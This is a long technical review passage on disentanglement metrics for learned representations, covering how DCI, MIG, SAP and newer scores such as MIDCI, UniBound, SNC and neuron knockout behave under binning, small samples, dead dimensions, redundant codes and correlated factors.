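*An extension of disentanglement metrics and its application to voice* (Zhang, Le Blouch and colleagues, 2023) uses a procedure called latent decimation to test whether a factor sits in a single dimension. The procedure removes the most important dimension for the factor, trains a new predictor on the remaining dimensions and records its accuracy, then repeats these steps until one dimension is left. If the factor sits in one dimension, accuracy should drop sharply at the first removal.

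The data were artificial vowels with five factors: three formants (the resonant frequencies that distinguish one vowel from another), the pitch, and the rate at which the pitch fades. A beta-TCVAE with eight dimensions appeared to separate the formants almost perfectly, since boosted trees gave a single dimension 98% to 100% of the importance for each formant. But when that dimension was removed, the other dimensions still predicted the formants with decent accuracy.

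The order of importance was also unstable. For the first formant, c_8 initially ranked second to c_1. After c_1 was removed, c_2 ranked first, and c_8 ranked first only after five removals. In latent traversals, however, each formant seemed to change with only one dimension. A new predictor could use the extra information, but there was no obvious sign that the decoder did.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose MIDCI, which fills the matrix with mutual information divided by the factor's entropy and then applies the usual formulas for D and C. With MIDCI, the largest entries for the formants fell to between 74% and 84%. Completeness for the first formant, calculated from the published matrices, drops from about 0.96 to 0.51. MIDCI also shows how little information the code holds about pitch. DCI gave c_8 51% of the importance for pitch, but c_8 carried only 12% of pitch's entropy.

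Across models with 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, MIDCI's ranking of dimensions by importance was closer on average to the ranking from decimation than DCI's was. For rotation and azimuth in image data, DCI's ranking was sometimes closer. A likely reason is that MIDCI scores each dimension alone and misses information that two dimensions carry together.

Neither matrix is right for every factor, so it makes sense to compute both. Locatello and colleagues also recommend this, after finding that changing the matrix often changed how the same reducing rule ranked models. The DCI disentanglement rule was more sensitive to this change than the gap rules of MIG and SAP. A paper that claims high completeness should also report accuracy after removing each factor's best dimension.

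### Twenty bins

Mutual information avoids the choice of probe but usually requires a choice of bins. For MIG, Locatello and colleagues encode 10,000 images and sort each code dimension into 20 bins. They then estimate

I(c; z) = Σ_a Σ_b P(a, b) log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the share of images with the code in bin a and the factor in bin b.

Coarse bins lower the mutual information estimate by merging distinct values. Suppose a dimension copies a position with 32 equally likely values. With 20 bins of equal width, 12 bins hold two values each and 8 hold one. The estimate is then 4.25 bits out of 5, so the entry for a perfect copy is 0.85. With 10 bins, it is 0.66. Sorting the factor into the same 20 bins brings the entry back to 1, because the factor's entropy also drops to 4.25 bits. A paper therefore has to state whether the factors were binned as well as the codes.

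Fine bins, by contrast, make scores based on mutual information sensitive to noise, because noise moves codes into neighbouring bins. When Carbonneau and colleagues added increasing noise to a one-to-one code, it affected these scores more than the predictor-based D and C.

With few samples, binning also makes unrelated variables appear to share information. The next table assumes two independent variables, each with 20 equally likely bins. Their true mutual information is 0, but random unevenness in the counts makes the expected estimate positive. The last column gives the approximate MIG when one code dimension captures the factor perfectly and the other is unrelated to it.

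| Samples | Expected estimate for unrelated variables | MIG of a perfect code |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03 bits | 0.99 |
| 500 | 0.6 bits | 0.86 |
| 100 | 1.9 bits | 0.54 |

A dimension that perfectly encodes a factor already has the maximum mutual information with it, so the error raises only the second-highest value and shrinks the gap. Joshi and colleagues found a similar shortfall, with perfect codes scoring a MIG of about 0.8 when there were 1,000 samples and at least five independent factors. Scoring the true factor values as if they were a code, with the same bins and sample size, reveals the problem and gives the practical maximum for that set-up.

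### Mean codes and sampled codes

Locatello and colleagues compute MIG on the encoder's mean instead of sampled codes, which changes what MIG measures. They do this because people normally use the mean as the representation, so scoring samples would evaluate a different code.

Using the mean can make a nearly constant dimension affect the score, such as the one in the SAP example that varied by only a thousandth of a unit. Twenty bins fitted to that narrow range still recover the factor, so if another dimension already stores it, the gap falls to 0. Locatello and colleagues exclude dimensions with a variance below 0.05 when they compute the FactorVAE score, but describe no such rule for MIG or DCI.

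They found this difference in their trained models by measuring total correlation, which is 0 when the code dimensions are independent, with a Gaussian fitted to 10,000 codes. For beta-VAE and beta-TCVAE, stronger regularisation lowered the total correlation of the sampled codes but raised that of the means. A model can therefore meet its training goal of independent sampled codes and still have strongly dependent means, which the metrics score. A paper should state which codes it scored and give the variance of each dimension's mean beside the encoder's noise.

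### How many samples are enough

Joshi and colleagues tested sample sizes from 50 to 5,000 on hand-built codes for five factors, so training could not affect the results. D needed about 500 samples to settle. Below 200, its confidence intervals were wide, especially for entangled codes. Doubling the length of an entangled code increased the variance further. With 50 samples, MIG returned no value for any combination of factors and codes. Joshi and colleagues place MIG with D among the scores that need roughly 500 samples or more. A score based on simple correlations mostly settled by 100.

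When Locatello and colleagues scored trained models twice with 10,000 examples, the two rankings were similar, but rankings were much less stable with 100 examples.

Small samples also favour some representations over others. Eastwood and colleagues trained MLP probes on subsets of MPI3D-Real and found that the differences between artificial and learned representations, and between short and long ones, shrank as the subsets grew. With few labels, a comparison partly measures how quickly a probe can learn from each representation.

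A random code can also score above 0 when it has many dimensions and few samples. Joshi and colleagues found moderate inflation in D and some in MIG, and recommend scoring a random code with the same number of dimensions, factors and samples for comparison. This matters most for large models, and their example is a language model with 4,096 internal dimensions and a few hundred samples. The probe also affects the inflation, but they describe their own DCI probe as boosted trees in one place and lasso in another.

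Scoring a random code gives the minimum for a given choice of probe or bins and sample size, and scoring the true factors gives the maximum. Repeating the calculation on fresh samples shows how much of the difference between two models' scores is sampling error.

### When a dead dimension breaks the calculation

Even with plenty of samples, dead dimensions can make DCI infinite or undefined. If no probe uses c_i, its row total is 0, and the first step of the disentanglement score, D, divides 0 by 0. The result is "not a number", which makes all of D undefined even though the row should have no weight. A single zero in an active row can also break the calculation, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. Eastwood and colleagues avoid this by defining 0 log 0 as 0, but an empty row needs its own rule.

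Empty rows in the importance matrix can be left out, or a programmer can add a tiny constant to every entry. With the constant, the row weights keep empty rows from noticeably changing D. Completeness, however, is a plain average over factors. If a factor has no importances, the constant makes its column uniform and its C_j 0, and that 0 counts fully in the average. Leaving the factor out would give a higher C for the same code.

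Rescaling the code dimensions before fitting the lasso also requires dividing by 0 when a dimension is constant. When a dimension is nearly constant, rescaling magnifies rounding errors until they look like a normal code dimension.

An infinite or missing score is easy to notice, but dropping the failed runs makes the problem harder to see, because the average then covers only models without dead dimensions. A paper should report the number of active dimensions in each model, the threshold that defines them, the rule for empty rows and columns, and the number of excluded runs.

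## Encodings that the scores misread

Some errors remain even when every entry in the factor–code matrix is exact. Louis Mahon, Lei Sha and Thomas Lukasiewicz describe two of them in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*. MIG and SAP can treat the same code dimension as the best for two different factors. They can also miss information that can be recovered only from several dimensions together.

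### One dimension matched to two factors

Mahon and colleagues imagine a dataset with equal numbers of blue squares, blue circles, yellow squares and yellow circles, and a code with two binary dimensions. The first, c_1, is 0 for every blue square, 1 for every yellow circle, and random for blue circles and yellow squares. Guessing either the colour or the shape from c_1 is therefore right 75% of the time. The second dimension, c_2, is noise.

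Now suppose c_2 changes so that it predicts shape with 70% accuracy and still carries no information about colour. MIG and SAP both fall, but Mahon and colleagues argue that the code has improved. To make the original code one-to-one, training would have to add shape to c_2 and remove it from c_1. In the changed code, only the removal is left to do.

| | c_2 is noise | c_2 predicts shape at 70% |
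|---|---|---|
| Bits about colour in c_1 and c_2 | 0.19, 0 | 0.19, 0 |
| Bits about shape in c_1 and c_2 | 0.19, 0 | 0.19, 0.12 |
| MIG | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| SAP | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| DCI disentanglement (D) | 0 | 0.24 |
| DCI completeness (C) | 1 | 0.52 |
| Mean of D and C | 0.50 | 0.38 |

For SAP, the entries are accuracies. The colour gap is 0.25 (0.75 − 0.50) in both codes, but the shape gap shrinks from 0.25 to 0.05 (0.75 − 0.70), so SAP, the average of the two gaps, falls from 0.25 to 0.15. With R² instead of accuracy, it falls from 0.25 to 0.17.

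The DCI values in the table measure importance by mutual information. Mahon and colleagues also tried two measures based on accuracy, and the mean of D and C fell each time. But only C falls under all three measures, while D rises because c_2 now encodes only one factor. Eastwood and Williams report D and C separately, so this example does not show a fault in DCI as they defined it.

Like C, MIG and SAP fall because two dimensions now hold the information about shape instead of one. This fall is correct for measures of completeness, but it misleads someone who uses them to track progress towards a one-to-one code. As c_2 becomes more accurate, SAP keeps falling until it reaches 0.125 at 75% accuracy, and it returns to 0.25 only when c_2 predicts shape perfectly. MIG regains its original value at about 85%. Anyone who used SAP to choose between stages of training would therefore prefer the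 noisy c_2 to any improvement short of perfect accuracy.

Trained models also show the double match. In a beta-TCVAE trained on 3DShapes, the same dimension had the most mutual information with both size and a colour factor. Mahon and colleagues show similar cases for several other models on dSprites, 3DShapes and MPI3D. Tokui and Sato (2021), in *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition*, were less concerned. In their VAEs, no dimension was the best match for more than two factors, and models in which one dimension served two factors had low scores anyway. This suggests that the double match does not distort the top of a ranking, but Mahon and colleagues want a score that also separates bad models from slightly better ones.

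The proposed remedy matches all the factors at once, each to a different dimension, and chooses the assignment with the largest total mutual information between factors and their dimensions. The Kuhn–Munkres algorithm, a standard method, finds this assignment efficiently. In the example, it matches colour to c_1 and shape to c_2.

### A factor hidden in two dimensions

The second error involves XOR, an operation on two bits that gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. Let z_1 and z_2 be independent fair bits, and let r be a random bit independent of both. The code is c_1 = z_1, c_2 = r, c_3 = z_1 XOR r and c_4 = z_2. The table leaves out c_4.

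| z_1 | r | c_1 | c_2 | c_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

c_2 and c_3 are each 1 half the time, whatever the value of z_1. Neither alone carries any information about z_1, so their entries in the matrix are 0. MIG is 1, and so is SAP if one fills the matrix with R² values. But c_2 and c_3 are equal exactly when z_1 is 0, so one could delete c_1 and still recover z_1 without error.

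It is debatable whether this code is entangled. No dimension mixes z_1 with z_2, so the code is modular, but it has a second copy of z_1, which makes it redundant like the copied code from earlier. MIG gives the earlier code 0.5, so it penalizes a copy stored in one dimension but not a copy split between two. This is inconsistent for a score meant to reward having each factor in one place. The spare copy matters most to someone who wants to remove a factor, such as a person's sex, from a code before passing it on. Someone who only wants to read z_1 from c_1 can ignore it.

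A small change to the code produces real mixing. If c_1 = z_1, c_2 = z_2 and c_3 = z_1 XOR z_2, the third dimension depends on both factors together but is independent of each one alone. MIG and R²-based SAP are still 1. D is also 1 when computed from mutual information, because the row for c_3 is all zeros.

Tokui and Sato separate these cases with partial information decomposition, which divides the information that two parts of a code hold about a factor into three kinds. Unique information is in only one part, redundant information is in both, and synergistic information is available only from the two together. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014), a paper on the underlying theory, uses XOR as its example of synergy. In the four-dimensional code, c_2 and c_3 hold z_1 synergistically, and the pair is redundant with c_1.

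Their score, UniBound, compares each dimension with all the others together:

UniBound = (1/K) Σ_j max_i [I(c_i; z_j) − I(c_rest; z_j)]₊ / H(z_j)

where c_rest is the code without c_i, and the subscript + replaces negative values with 0. For z_1, both terms are 1 bit, so the difference is 0. For z_2, it is 1. UniBound is therefore 0.5, the same as the MIG of the copied code.

Tokui and Sato tested how much MIG can miss by appending a noisy, rotated copy to a nearly perfect code for five Gaussian factors. As the copy grew stronger, UniBound fell to 0, but MIG never lost more than about 10% of its value. Among the models they trained on dSprites, FactorVAE had a higher MIG than beta-VAE but a low UniBound. Its dimensions looked separate in pairs, but the other dimensions together repeated much of the information in each one. The results for trained models cover only the best half of each model's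 eight runs, selected for each score.

### When a DCI probe would notice

DCI trains its probe on the whole code, but neither a linear probe nor boosted trees would reveal the XOR copy. A linear probe can't detect it because no weighted sum of c_2 and c_3 predicts z_1. Decision trees can represent XOR, but a test on c_1 removes all the error at once, while a first test on c_2 or c_3 removes none. Boosted trees would therefore give c_1 all the importance, and C would stay at 1.

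A flexible probe can predict z_1 better by using c_2 and c_3 if c_1 is an imperfect copy of z_1. It may also use them if c_1 is sometimes unavailable, as in a random forest whose trees consider only a random subset of dimensions at each split. For a fully sensitive measure, one can retrain an ideal probe on every subset of dimensions and average how much each dimension adds. This gives c_1 two thirds of the importance for z_1, and c_2 and c_3 one sixth each. C falls to 0.69, but D remains 1 because c_2 and c_3 help predict only z_1. In the three-dimensional code with real mixing, the same calculation gives a D of 0.23.

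### Proofs and counterexamples

Sepliarskaia and colleagues test whether each score is high for every code that has the property it measures and low for every code that lacks it. They judge DCI by modularity, and MIG and SAP by completeness.

They conclude from the counterexamples described earlier that DCI and SAP fail both requirements. DCI is too low when a dimension's minor importances are spread over many factors, and too high when the code barely captures one of the factors. SAP is too low when each dimension is a strongly curved function of its factor, and too high when an extra dimension mixes the factors in a way that a linear fit does not detect.

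The other counterexamples concern the older scores. In one code, each of the three dimensions is a nearly equal mixture of three factors, such as 0.5z_1 + 0.4z_2 + 0.5z_3. The code still gets a perfect FactorVAE score, because holding a factor fixed reduces the variance of one dimension slightly more than the others, and the classifier can identify the factor from that dimension's index alone.

They find that only MIG, of the five existing scores they test, meets both requirements, and they say their own score, DCIMIG, does too. Their proof that MIG meets the first requirement is sound. If one dimension determines a factor and the others are independent of it, the largest entry equals the factor's entropy and the second-largest is 0, so the gap is 1 after normalization. For the second requirement, they argue that a high MIG means a change in a factor mainly affects one dimension. The XOR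 code is a counterexample. If z_1 changes while r stays the same, both c_1 and c_3 flip, yet MIG is 1. They overlook dimensions that carry information only in combination.

Another of their examples links these results to the matching fault. Two factors, z_1 and z_2, have an entropy of 1 bit each, and the code has three dimensions. The first dimension carries *a* bits about z_1, the second carries *b* bits about each factor, and the third carries *a* bits about z_2. MIG is then |a − b|, and D computed from mutual information is a / (a + b).

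If *a* is 0.05 and *b* is 0.9, MIG is 0.85 because the mixed dimension is the best one for both factors, but D is 0.05. If *a* is 0.05 and *b* is 0.001, MIG is 0.05 but D is 0.98, although the code contains almost no information about either factor. DCIMIG equals *a* whatever *b* is, so it is 0.05 in both cases. In the colour-and-shape example, DCIMIG rises from 0 to 0.06, while MIG and SAP fall.

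### Single-neuron classification and neuron knockout

Mahon and colleagues propose two new scores, both of which start from the one-to-one matching. They call a code dimension a neuron. Single-neuron classification (SNC) measures how well the matched dimension predicts its factor on its own. One sorts the dimension's values into as many bins as the factor has values, pairs the bins with the values, and counts how often they agree. If *a* is this accuracy and *r* is the agreement expected by chance, then

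SNC = max(0, (a − r) / (1 − r))

For a balanced binary factor, r is 0.5. In the colour-and-shape example, SNC is initially 0.5 for colour and 0 for shape, so the average is 0.25. When c_2 begins to predict shape, SNC for shape rises to 0.4 and the average rises to 0.45.

Neuron knockout (NK) tests whether the rest of the code also contains the factor. It is the drop in accuracy from an MLP trained to predict the factor from the whole code to one trained without the matched dimension. In the XOR code, NK is 0 for z_1 because the second MLP can still use c_2 and c_3. It is also 0 for a factor with a plain copy, so NK doesn't distinguish the two kinds of redundancy. It also doesn't reflect the improvement in the colour-and-shape example, since c_1 still predicts shape at 75% without c_2.

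PartedVAE is a VAE variant that can be trained with some labels or none, and WeakDE uses a small number of labels. The results below are for 3DShapes, in percent and averaged over factors.

| Model | SNC | Linear probe, whole code | MLP, whole code | NK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE | 20 | 79 | 100 | 8 |
| Beta-TCVAE | 20 | 76 | 100 | 8 |
| FactorVAE | 17 | 65 | 98 | 17 |
| PartedVAE | 44 | 71 | 96 | 60 |
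| PartedVAE, some labels | 68 | 65 | 89 | 42 |
| WeakDE | 15 | 73 | 100 | 3 |

For the beta-VAE, the matched dimensions alone reach 20% accuracy, while the whole code reaches almost 100%. Mahon and colleagues take this as evidence that the code spreads its factors over several dimensions. Some of the gap must come from the method, since SNC uses simple bins and the whole code is classified with a neural network. NK is better evidence because it uses a neural network both with and without the supposedly essential dimension. Removing that dimension lowers the beta-VAE's accuracy by only 8 points.

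Mahon and colleagues note that this redundancy has the advantage of making a code fault-tolerant, since the code survives the loss of any one dimension. Fault tolerance was one of the original arguments for spreading information across a network. If a code is disentangled in the strict one-to-one sense, losing one dimension removes a factor completely.

### Unseen combinations of familiar features

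To find out which scores predict something useful, Mahon and colleagues tested whether a model's codes help a classifier recognise new combinations of shape and size. They removed every image with a particular combination, such as large circles, and trained the model on the rest, which still included small circles and large squares. They then trained an MLP to predict the factors from the codes of the training images and tested it on the removed ones. They did this for five combinations on dSprites, eight on 3DShapes and six on MPI3D.

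The table shows how often the MLP identified both shape and size correctly, as a percentage adjusted for chance. MTD is a fully supervised method that assigns a group of dimensions to each factor.

| Model | dSprites | 3DShapes | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE | 0 | 14.8 | 2.3 |
| Beta-TCVAE | 0 | 17.7 | 0 |
| FactorVAE | 0.9 | 6.4 | 0 |
| PartedVAE | 0 | 18.5 | 0 |
| PartedVAE, some labels | 0 | 30.3 | 0 |
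| WeakDE | 0 | 7.8 | 0 |
| MTD | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On random test images from 3DShapes, the same models identified shape at least 76% of the time and size at least 94%, so the new combinations caused the failures. The MLP often got one of the two factors right. With the beta-VAE on dSprites, it identified the size in 62% of cases and the shape in none.

These results may be partly due to the classifier. If there are no large circles in the training set, a classifier can learn that a large object is never a circle, even when the code separates size and shape perfectly. To address this, Mahon and colleagues repeated the test with a linear classifier, which they argue couldn't learn such a rule. It did even worse on the combinations. But a linear classifier can still learn to count large size as evidence against a circle, so the classifier may still explain part of the failure. Running the test on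 the true factor values would show how much.

They then correlated each score with accuracy on the new combinations, leaving out MTD.

| Score | All three datasets | 3DShapes only |
|---|---|---|
| SNC | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| NK | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| MIG | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| SAP | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| DCI completeness | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| DCI informativeness | 0.54 | 0.74 |

SNC has the highest correlation in both columns, but the evidence that it is the best predictor is weak. The first column uses 18 points, and 12 of them, from dSprites and MPI3D, have an accuracy close to 0. The second uses six models, so the 95% confidence interval for SNC runs from about 0.12 to 0.98. Without one of those models, the PartedVAE that used labels, the published averages give a correlation of about 0.43 for SNC and 0.66 for MIG.

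Mahon and colleagues also computed SNC and NK from only the two factors in the test, shape and size, but averaged the older scores over all factors. When they restricted SAP to the same two factors and multiplied the results, as they had for SNC, its correlation with performance over all datasets doubled to 0.63. The same change lowered MIG's correlation on 3DShapes to 0.64. No version of an older score had a higher correlation than SNC. The 2024 journal version fairly says that most scores correlate with performance "to varying degrees".

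Other studies disagree about whether disentanglement helps with new combinations. Montero and colleagues found no relation in VAEs, but they measured success by how accurately the decoder drew the new images. Mahon and colleagues object that this tests the decoder as well as the code. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) cites the Montero study and another on VAEs as finding either no correlation or an inverse one. In VAEs trained on images of letters, *Disentanglement and Compositionality of Letter Identity and Letter Position* (2024) found a correlation of only 0.13, which was not statistically significant.

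The results are more positive for larger vision models. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) reports a finding by Abbasi and colleagues on CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. Models with higher scores on metrics such as DCI did better on unusual pairs of objects and attributes. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) used a different measure of disentanglement and also found that it correlated positively with vision transformers' performance on unseen pairs of shape and colour.

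Differences in test difficulty may explain some of the disagreement. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) grades tests by how closely the new images resemble the training images. On the easier tests, a model can succeed while entangling several factors, as long as it has seen those factors together in the right combination, so success is poor evidence of disentanglement.

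## Correlated factors, missing factors and oversized codes

Most of the hand-built codes so far had independent factors and few spare dimensions. Factors in real data are rarely independent. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of foot length and body height, which rise together across a population, although it is easy to imagine either changing alone. Joshi and colleagues tested how the scores behave in such cases, again using hand-built codes. They also generated the factors by formula, so they knew the right verdict in advance.

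### Two axes and a resistor

The tests vary, among other things, how the factors depend on each other. The example is a resistor with four measured properties: temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. Resistance rises steadily with temperature, so either determines the other. Voltage is the product of current and resistance, V = IR, so calculating it requires both. Only two of the four properties can vary freely, so a code that stores just temperature and current loses no information.

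The resistor example includes factors determined exactly by one other factor and factors determined exactly by several together. Factors can also be independent, or they can be correlated but still vary somewhat separately, as height and foot length do.

The other axis is how the code is arranged. The table gives examples for two factors.

| Code | Example |
|---|---|
| Rescaled copies | 2z_1, −z_2 |
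| Curved copies | z_1³, z_2³ |
| Linear mixtures | z_1 + z_2, z_1 − z_2 |
| Dropped factor | z_1 |
| Duplicates | 1.3z_1, −0.7z_2, 0.9z_1, −1.5z_2 |
| Groups | sin z_1, cos z_1, sin z_2, cos z_2 |
| Copies plus mixtures | tanh z_1, z_2³, z_1z_2 |
| Long linear mixtures | four different weighted sums of z_1 and z_2 |
| Random | numbers unrelated to either factor |

### Four requirements

Joshi and colleagues want a score to have four properties. First, changing the correlation between factors should not change the score if the formula for the code stays the same. Second, the score should be 1 if the code recovers every freely varying factor, even with fewer dimensions than factors, and below 1 if the code loses one. Third, lengthening the code should not change the score if the factors remain recoverable in the same sense. Fourth, a random code should score about 0.

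The table gives ratings for DCI disentanglement (D), MIG and two simpler scores, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) and R². MCC is the average absolute correlation between factors and code dimensions, using the one-to-one pairing that maximizes this average. R² measures how well a probe on the whole code predicts each factor, averaged over factors.

| Requirement | D | MIG | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
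| Unaffected by correlation | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Counts the freely varying factors | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Unaffected by extra dimensions | No | No | No | No |
| Near 0 for a random code | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |

### How correlation reverses a ranking

To show why correlation matters, let z_1 and z_2 be fair coin flips that are independent in one sample and match 90% of the time in another. The table gives scores for two codes on both samples, using an unpenalised linear probe for D and R² for SAP.

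| Code | Sample | D | MIG | SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c_1 = z_1, c_2 = z_2 | Independent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c_1 = z_1, c_2 = z_2 | 90% matching | 1 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| c_1 = z_1 + z_2, c_2 = z_1 − z_2 | Independent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c_1 = z_1 + z_2, c_2 = z_1 − z_2 | 90% matching | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

On the matching sample, MIG and SAP score the mixed code higher than the perfect one. In the perfect code, c_2 predicts z_1 well simply because z_2 does, and the gap rule counts this as duplication. In the mixed code, the sum c_1 reveals both flips whenever they match, while the difference c_2 is then 0 and carries almost no information about either flip. Since c_1 is much more informative than c_2 about both factors, both gaps are large.

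The linear probe avoids this mistake. Both codes determine the factors exactly, so the probe finds the same weights on either sample, apart from rescaling. Filling the matrix with mutual information instead loses this advantage, even with DCI's formula. D is then 0.07 for the perfect code on the matching sample.

Joshi and colleagues measured how correlation between factors affects MIG when there are at least five factors. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.99, the MIG of a perfect code fell from about 0.8 to about 0.2. MCC instead scores mixed codes too high, approaching 1 at high correlation, because a mixture of two nearly identical factors closely resembles both.

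D separated perfect codes from mixed ones better than MCC did, but it fell close to 0 for ten-factor linear mixtures that Joshi and colleagues describe as only moderately entangled. They call this a false negative because undoing the mixture still recovers the factors, and a D near 0 doesn't distinguish such a code from a useless one.

This criticism is weaker than it sounds, because D is supposed to be low when dimensions mix factors, and DCI reports informativeness separately to show whether the factors are recoverable. The mixtures were also less mild than the description suggests. Joshi and colleagues randomly rotate the factors, stretch them by different amounts and randomly rotate them again. They measure entanglement by the amount of stretching, but even without stretching, each dimension mixes all ten factors. A random rotation of ten independent factors has an expected D of about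 0.11 with an unpenalised linear probe. A mild mixture, such as c_1 = z_1 + 0.1z_2 and c_2 = 0.1z_1 + z_2, has a D of 0.56.

### Models trained on correlated data

Correlation also affects what a model learns. A VAE's decoder assumes independent code dimensions. If height and foot length each had their own dimension, the decoder would generate very tall people with tiny feet more often than they appear in the training data, which contains hardly any. Träuble and colleagues prove that when the factors are correlated, a model with independent code dimensions can match the data perfectly only if it entangles the factors. The proof assumes that a smooth, reversible transformation connects the factors to the code.

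They then trained 2,880 VAEs without labels, using six methods on variants of dSprites, 3DShapes and MPI3D. Most variants had one correlated pair of factors, such as object size and viewing angle in one variant of 3DShapes. When the correlation was strong, one code dimension typically followed the two factors as they rose together, and another followed the smaller changes at right angles to that trend. This is close to the sum-and-difference code in the coin-flip example.

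To measure the mixing, Träuble and colleagues treated each entry of the importance matrix as a link between a factor and a dimension. They removed links below a threshold and recorded the highest threshold at which two factors were still connected. At the strongest correlation, this threshold was 0.38 for size and viewing angle, against a median of 0.09 for the other pairs. Without correlation, both figures were 0.08. The gap was smaller on the other datasets, with 0.17 against 0.13 on dSprites and 0.20 against 0.16 on MPI3D.

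The standard scores, including DCI, MIG and SAP, showed no clear trend with the strength of the correlation, whether the researchers scored the models on correlated or independent samples. Träuble and colleagues attribute this partly to averaging, and a small calculation supports this explanation. Suppose a code for six factors stores four cleanly and mixes the other two equally across two dimensions. If each factor's importances add up to 1, D is 0.87, and on independent samples MIG is 0.67. Both scores are 0 when computed on the mixed pair alone. Ordinary differences between training runs could easily hide a fault of that size in the overall score.

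When the researchers scored only the two correlated factors, DCI tracked the entanglement, while the other scores showed a weak trend or none. The coin flips suggest that, at least for correlated samples, this is because the gap rules of MIG and SAP can reward this kind of mixing.

A study of correlated data should therefore train on the correlated sample but score on one in which the factors vary independently. This restores the correct order of the two coin-flip codes on all three scores. The study should also report a separate score for the correlated pair, so that the other factors don't hide the fault.

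This is possible only if the factors can occur in every combination. Cows usually stand on grass, but a cow on sand is possible, so a researcher with a suitable image generator could render both equally often. The resistor doesn't meet the condition, because its current and resistance determine its voltage. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, build a training method on this condition. The method encourages each pair of code dimensions to cover all combinations of their values, without requiring the combinations to be equally common. In tests on more than 20,000 models, it raised D by up to 61% over standard VAEs.

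Keeping a correlation in a model can cause problems even when the correlation is a true fact about the data. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, describe an image classifier that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. Most jack-o'-lanterns in the relevant photographs had dark backgrounds. Explaining the error requires separating darkness from the object, even though the two are rarely separate in the data. In Träuble and colleagues' models, a stronger correlation between two factors made predictions of one depend more on the other, which would be a fairness problem if the other were a protected attribute such as sex.

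The damage is partly reversible. With 100 labelled images, a linear correction to the two mixed dimensions lowered the entanglement of size and viewing angle from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in one factor did better and often gave a perfect DCI score. Entanglement also does not always prevent a model from handling new combinations of factors. One of the entangled models could reconstruct objects whose size and viewing angle never occurred together in training.

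### When one factor determines another

Exact dependence can lower D even for a perfect code, as in the earlier example where z_2 is the cube of z_1 and trees can use either dimension for either factor. The size of the effect depends on the number of factors. Suppose the trees divide importance equally between the two dimensions. Each of these dimensions then has a D_i of 1 − log_K 2, and the rest have 1, so

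D = 1 − (2/K) log_K 2

This gives 0.83 for five factors and 0.98 for twenty. Joshi and colleagues observed the same pattern, a dip that shrank as the number of factors rose from 5 to 20 but did not vanish, even with more samples.

MIG falls further. Each of the two dimensions determines both factors, so the two gaps are 0 and the exact MIG is (K − 2)/K, or 0.6 with five factors. The two dimensions carry the same information, so the gap rule treats them as duplicates.

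With a linear probe, D stays at 1 because the matching copy leaves no error for the other dimension to correct. Joshi and colleagues instead say that a Gaussian variable and its cube are uncorrelated, but the correlation between the two is 0.77. Lasso also keeps D at 1, since its penalty slightly shrinks the weight on the matching copy but leaves the other dimension's weight at zero. The dip therefore suggests that, of the two probes the paper names, this experiment used trees.

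### Losing nine factors out of ten

The choice of probe also explains an apparent contradiction in the paper. In the opening figure, D stays perfect when a code drops nine of ten factors, and a proof in the appendix gives the same result for independent factors. But in a later experiment with independent factors, D declines steadily as the code drops more of them. Both results can be right because D depends on what the probe does with a factor it can't predict.

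Suppose there are K independent factors and the code contains exact copies of L of them. With lasso, the weights for a missing factor are 0 or close to it, since no dimension helps predict it. Each dimension's row in the importance matrix then has one large entry, for the factor that the dimension copies. D is therefore 1, however many factors are missing.

Tree importances, by contrast, add up to 1 even when the threshold tests don't improve the prediction, because the version that Eastwood and Williams use measures each dimension's share of those tests. For a lost factor, the trees test the available dimensions roughly at random, so each dimension gets an importance of about 1/L.

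A row then contains 1 for the factor that its dimension copies and 1/L for each of the K − L lost factors. Its total is K/L. Dividing by the total turns the entries into L/K for the copied factor and 1/K for each lost one. With these shares, the entropy formula simplifies to

D = (L/K) log_K L

The next table applies it to ten factors. R² is simply the share of factors that the code keeps.

| Factors kept | D with lasso | D with trees | R² |
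|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The two probes give opposite results for a code that keeps only one of ten factors. With trees, the code's only dimension receives all the importance for every factor, so it appears completely mixed. Lasso gives the code a perfect D of 1. That score is correct as a measure of modularity, because the dimension represents just one factor, but it doesn't show that the other nine are missing.

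The result depends on whether the importances for each factor must add up to 1, not on the type of probe itself. Rescaling lasso weights so that every column adds up to 1, as *DCI-ES* requires, makes the tiny accidental weights for a lost factor as influential as real ones. Trees would behave more like lasso if one recorded how much error each dimension removed and did not rescale the totals.

Neither version of D reliably shows when leaving out a factor is harmless. The table compares a code that drops one independent factor out of ten with a code that drops the cube of a factor it keeps. The second case assumes that the original, uncubed factor is Gaussian.

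| Dropped factor | D with lasso | D with trees |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the others | 1 | 0.86 |
| Cube of a kept factor | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Lasso gives the harmless omission the lower score because the dimension for z_1 is now also used to predict z_1³, so it appears to mix two factors. Trees correctly give the harmless omission the higher score, but neither omission scores 1. Joshi and colleagues found that D and R² stayed near 1 after the harmless omission, then fell as the code lost more factors.

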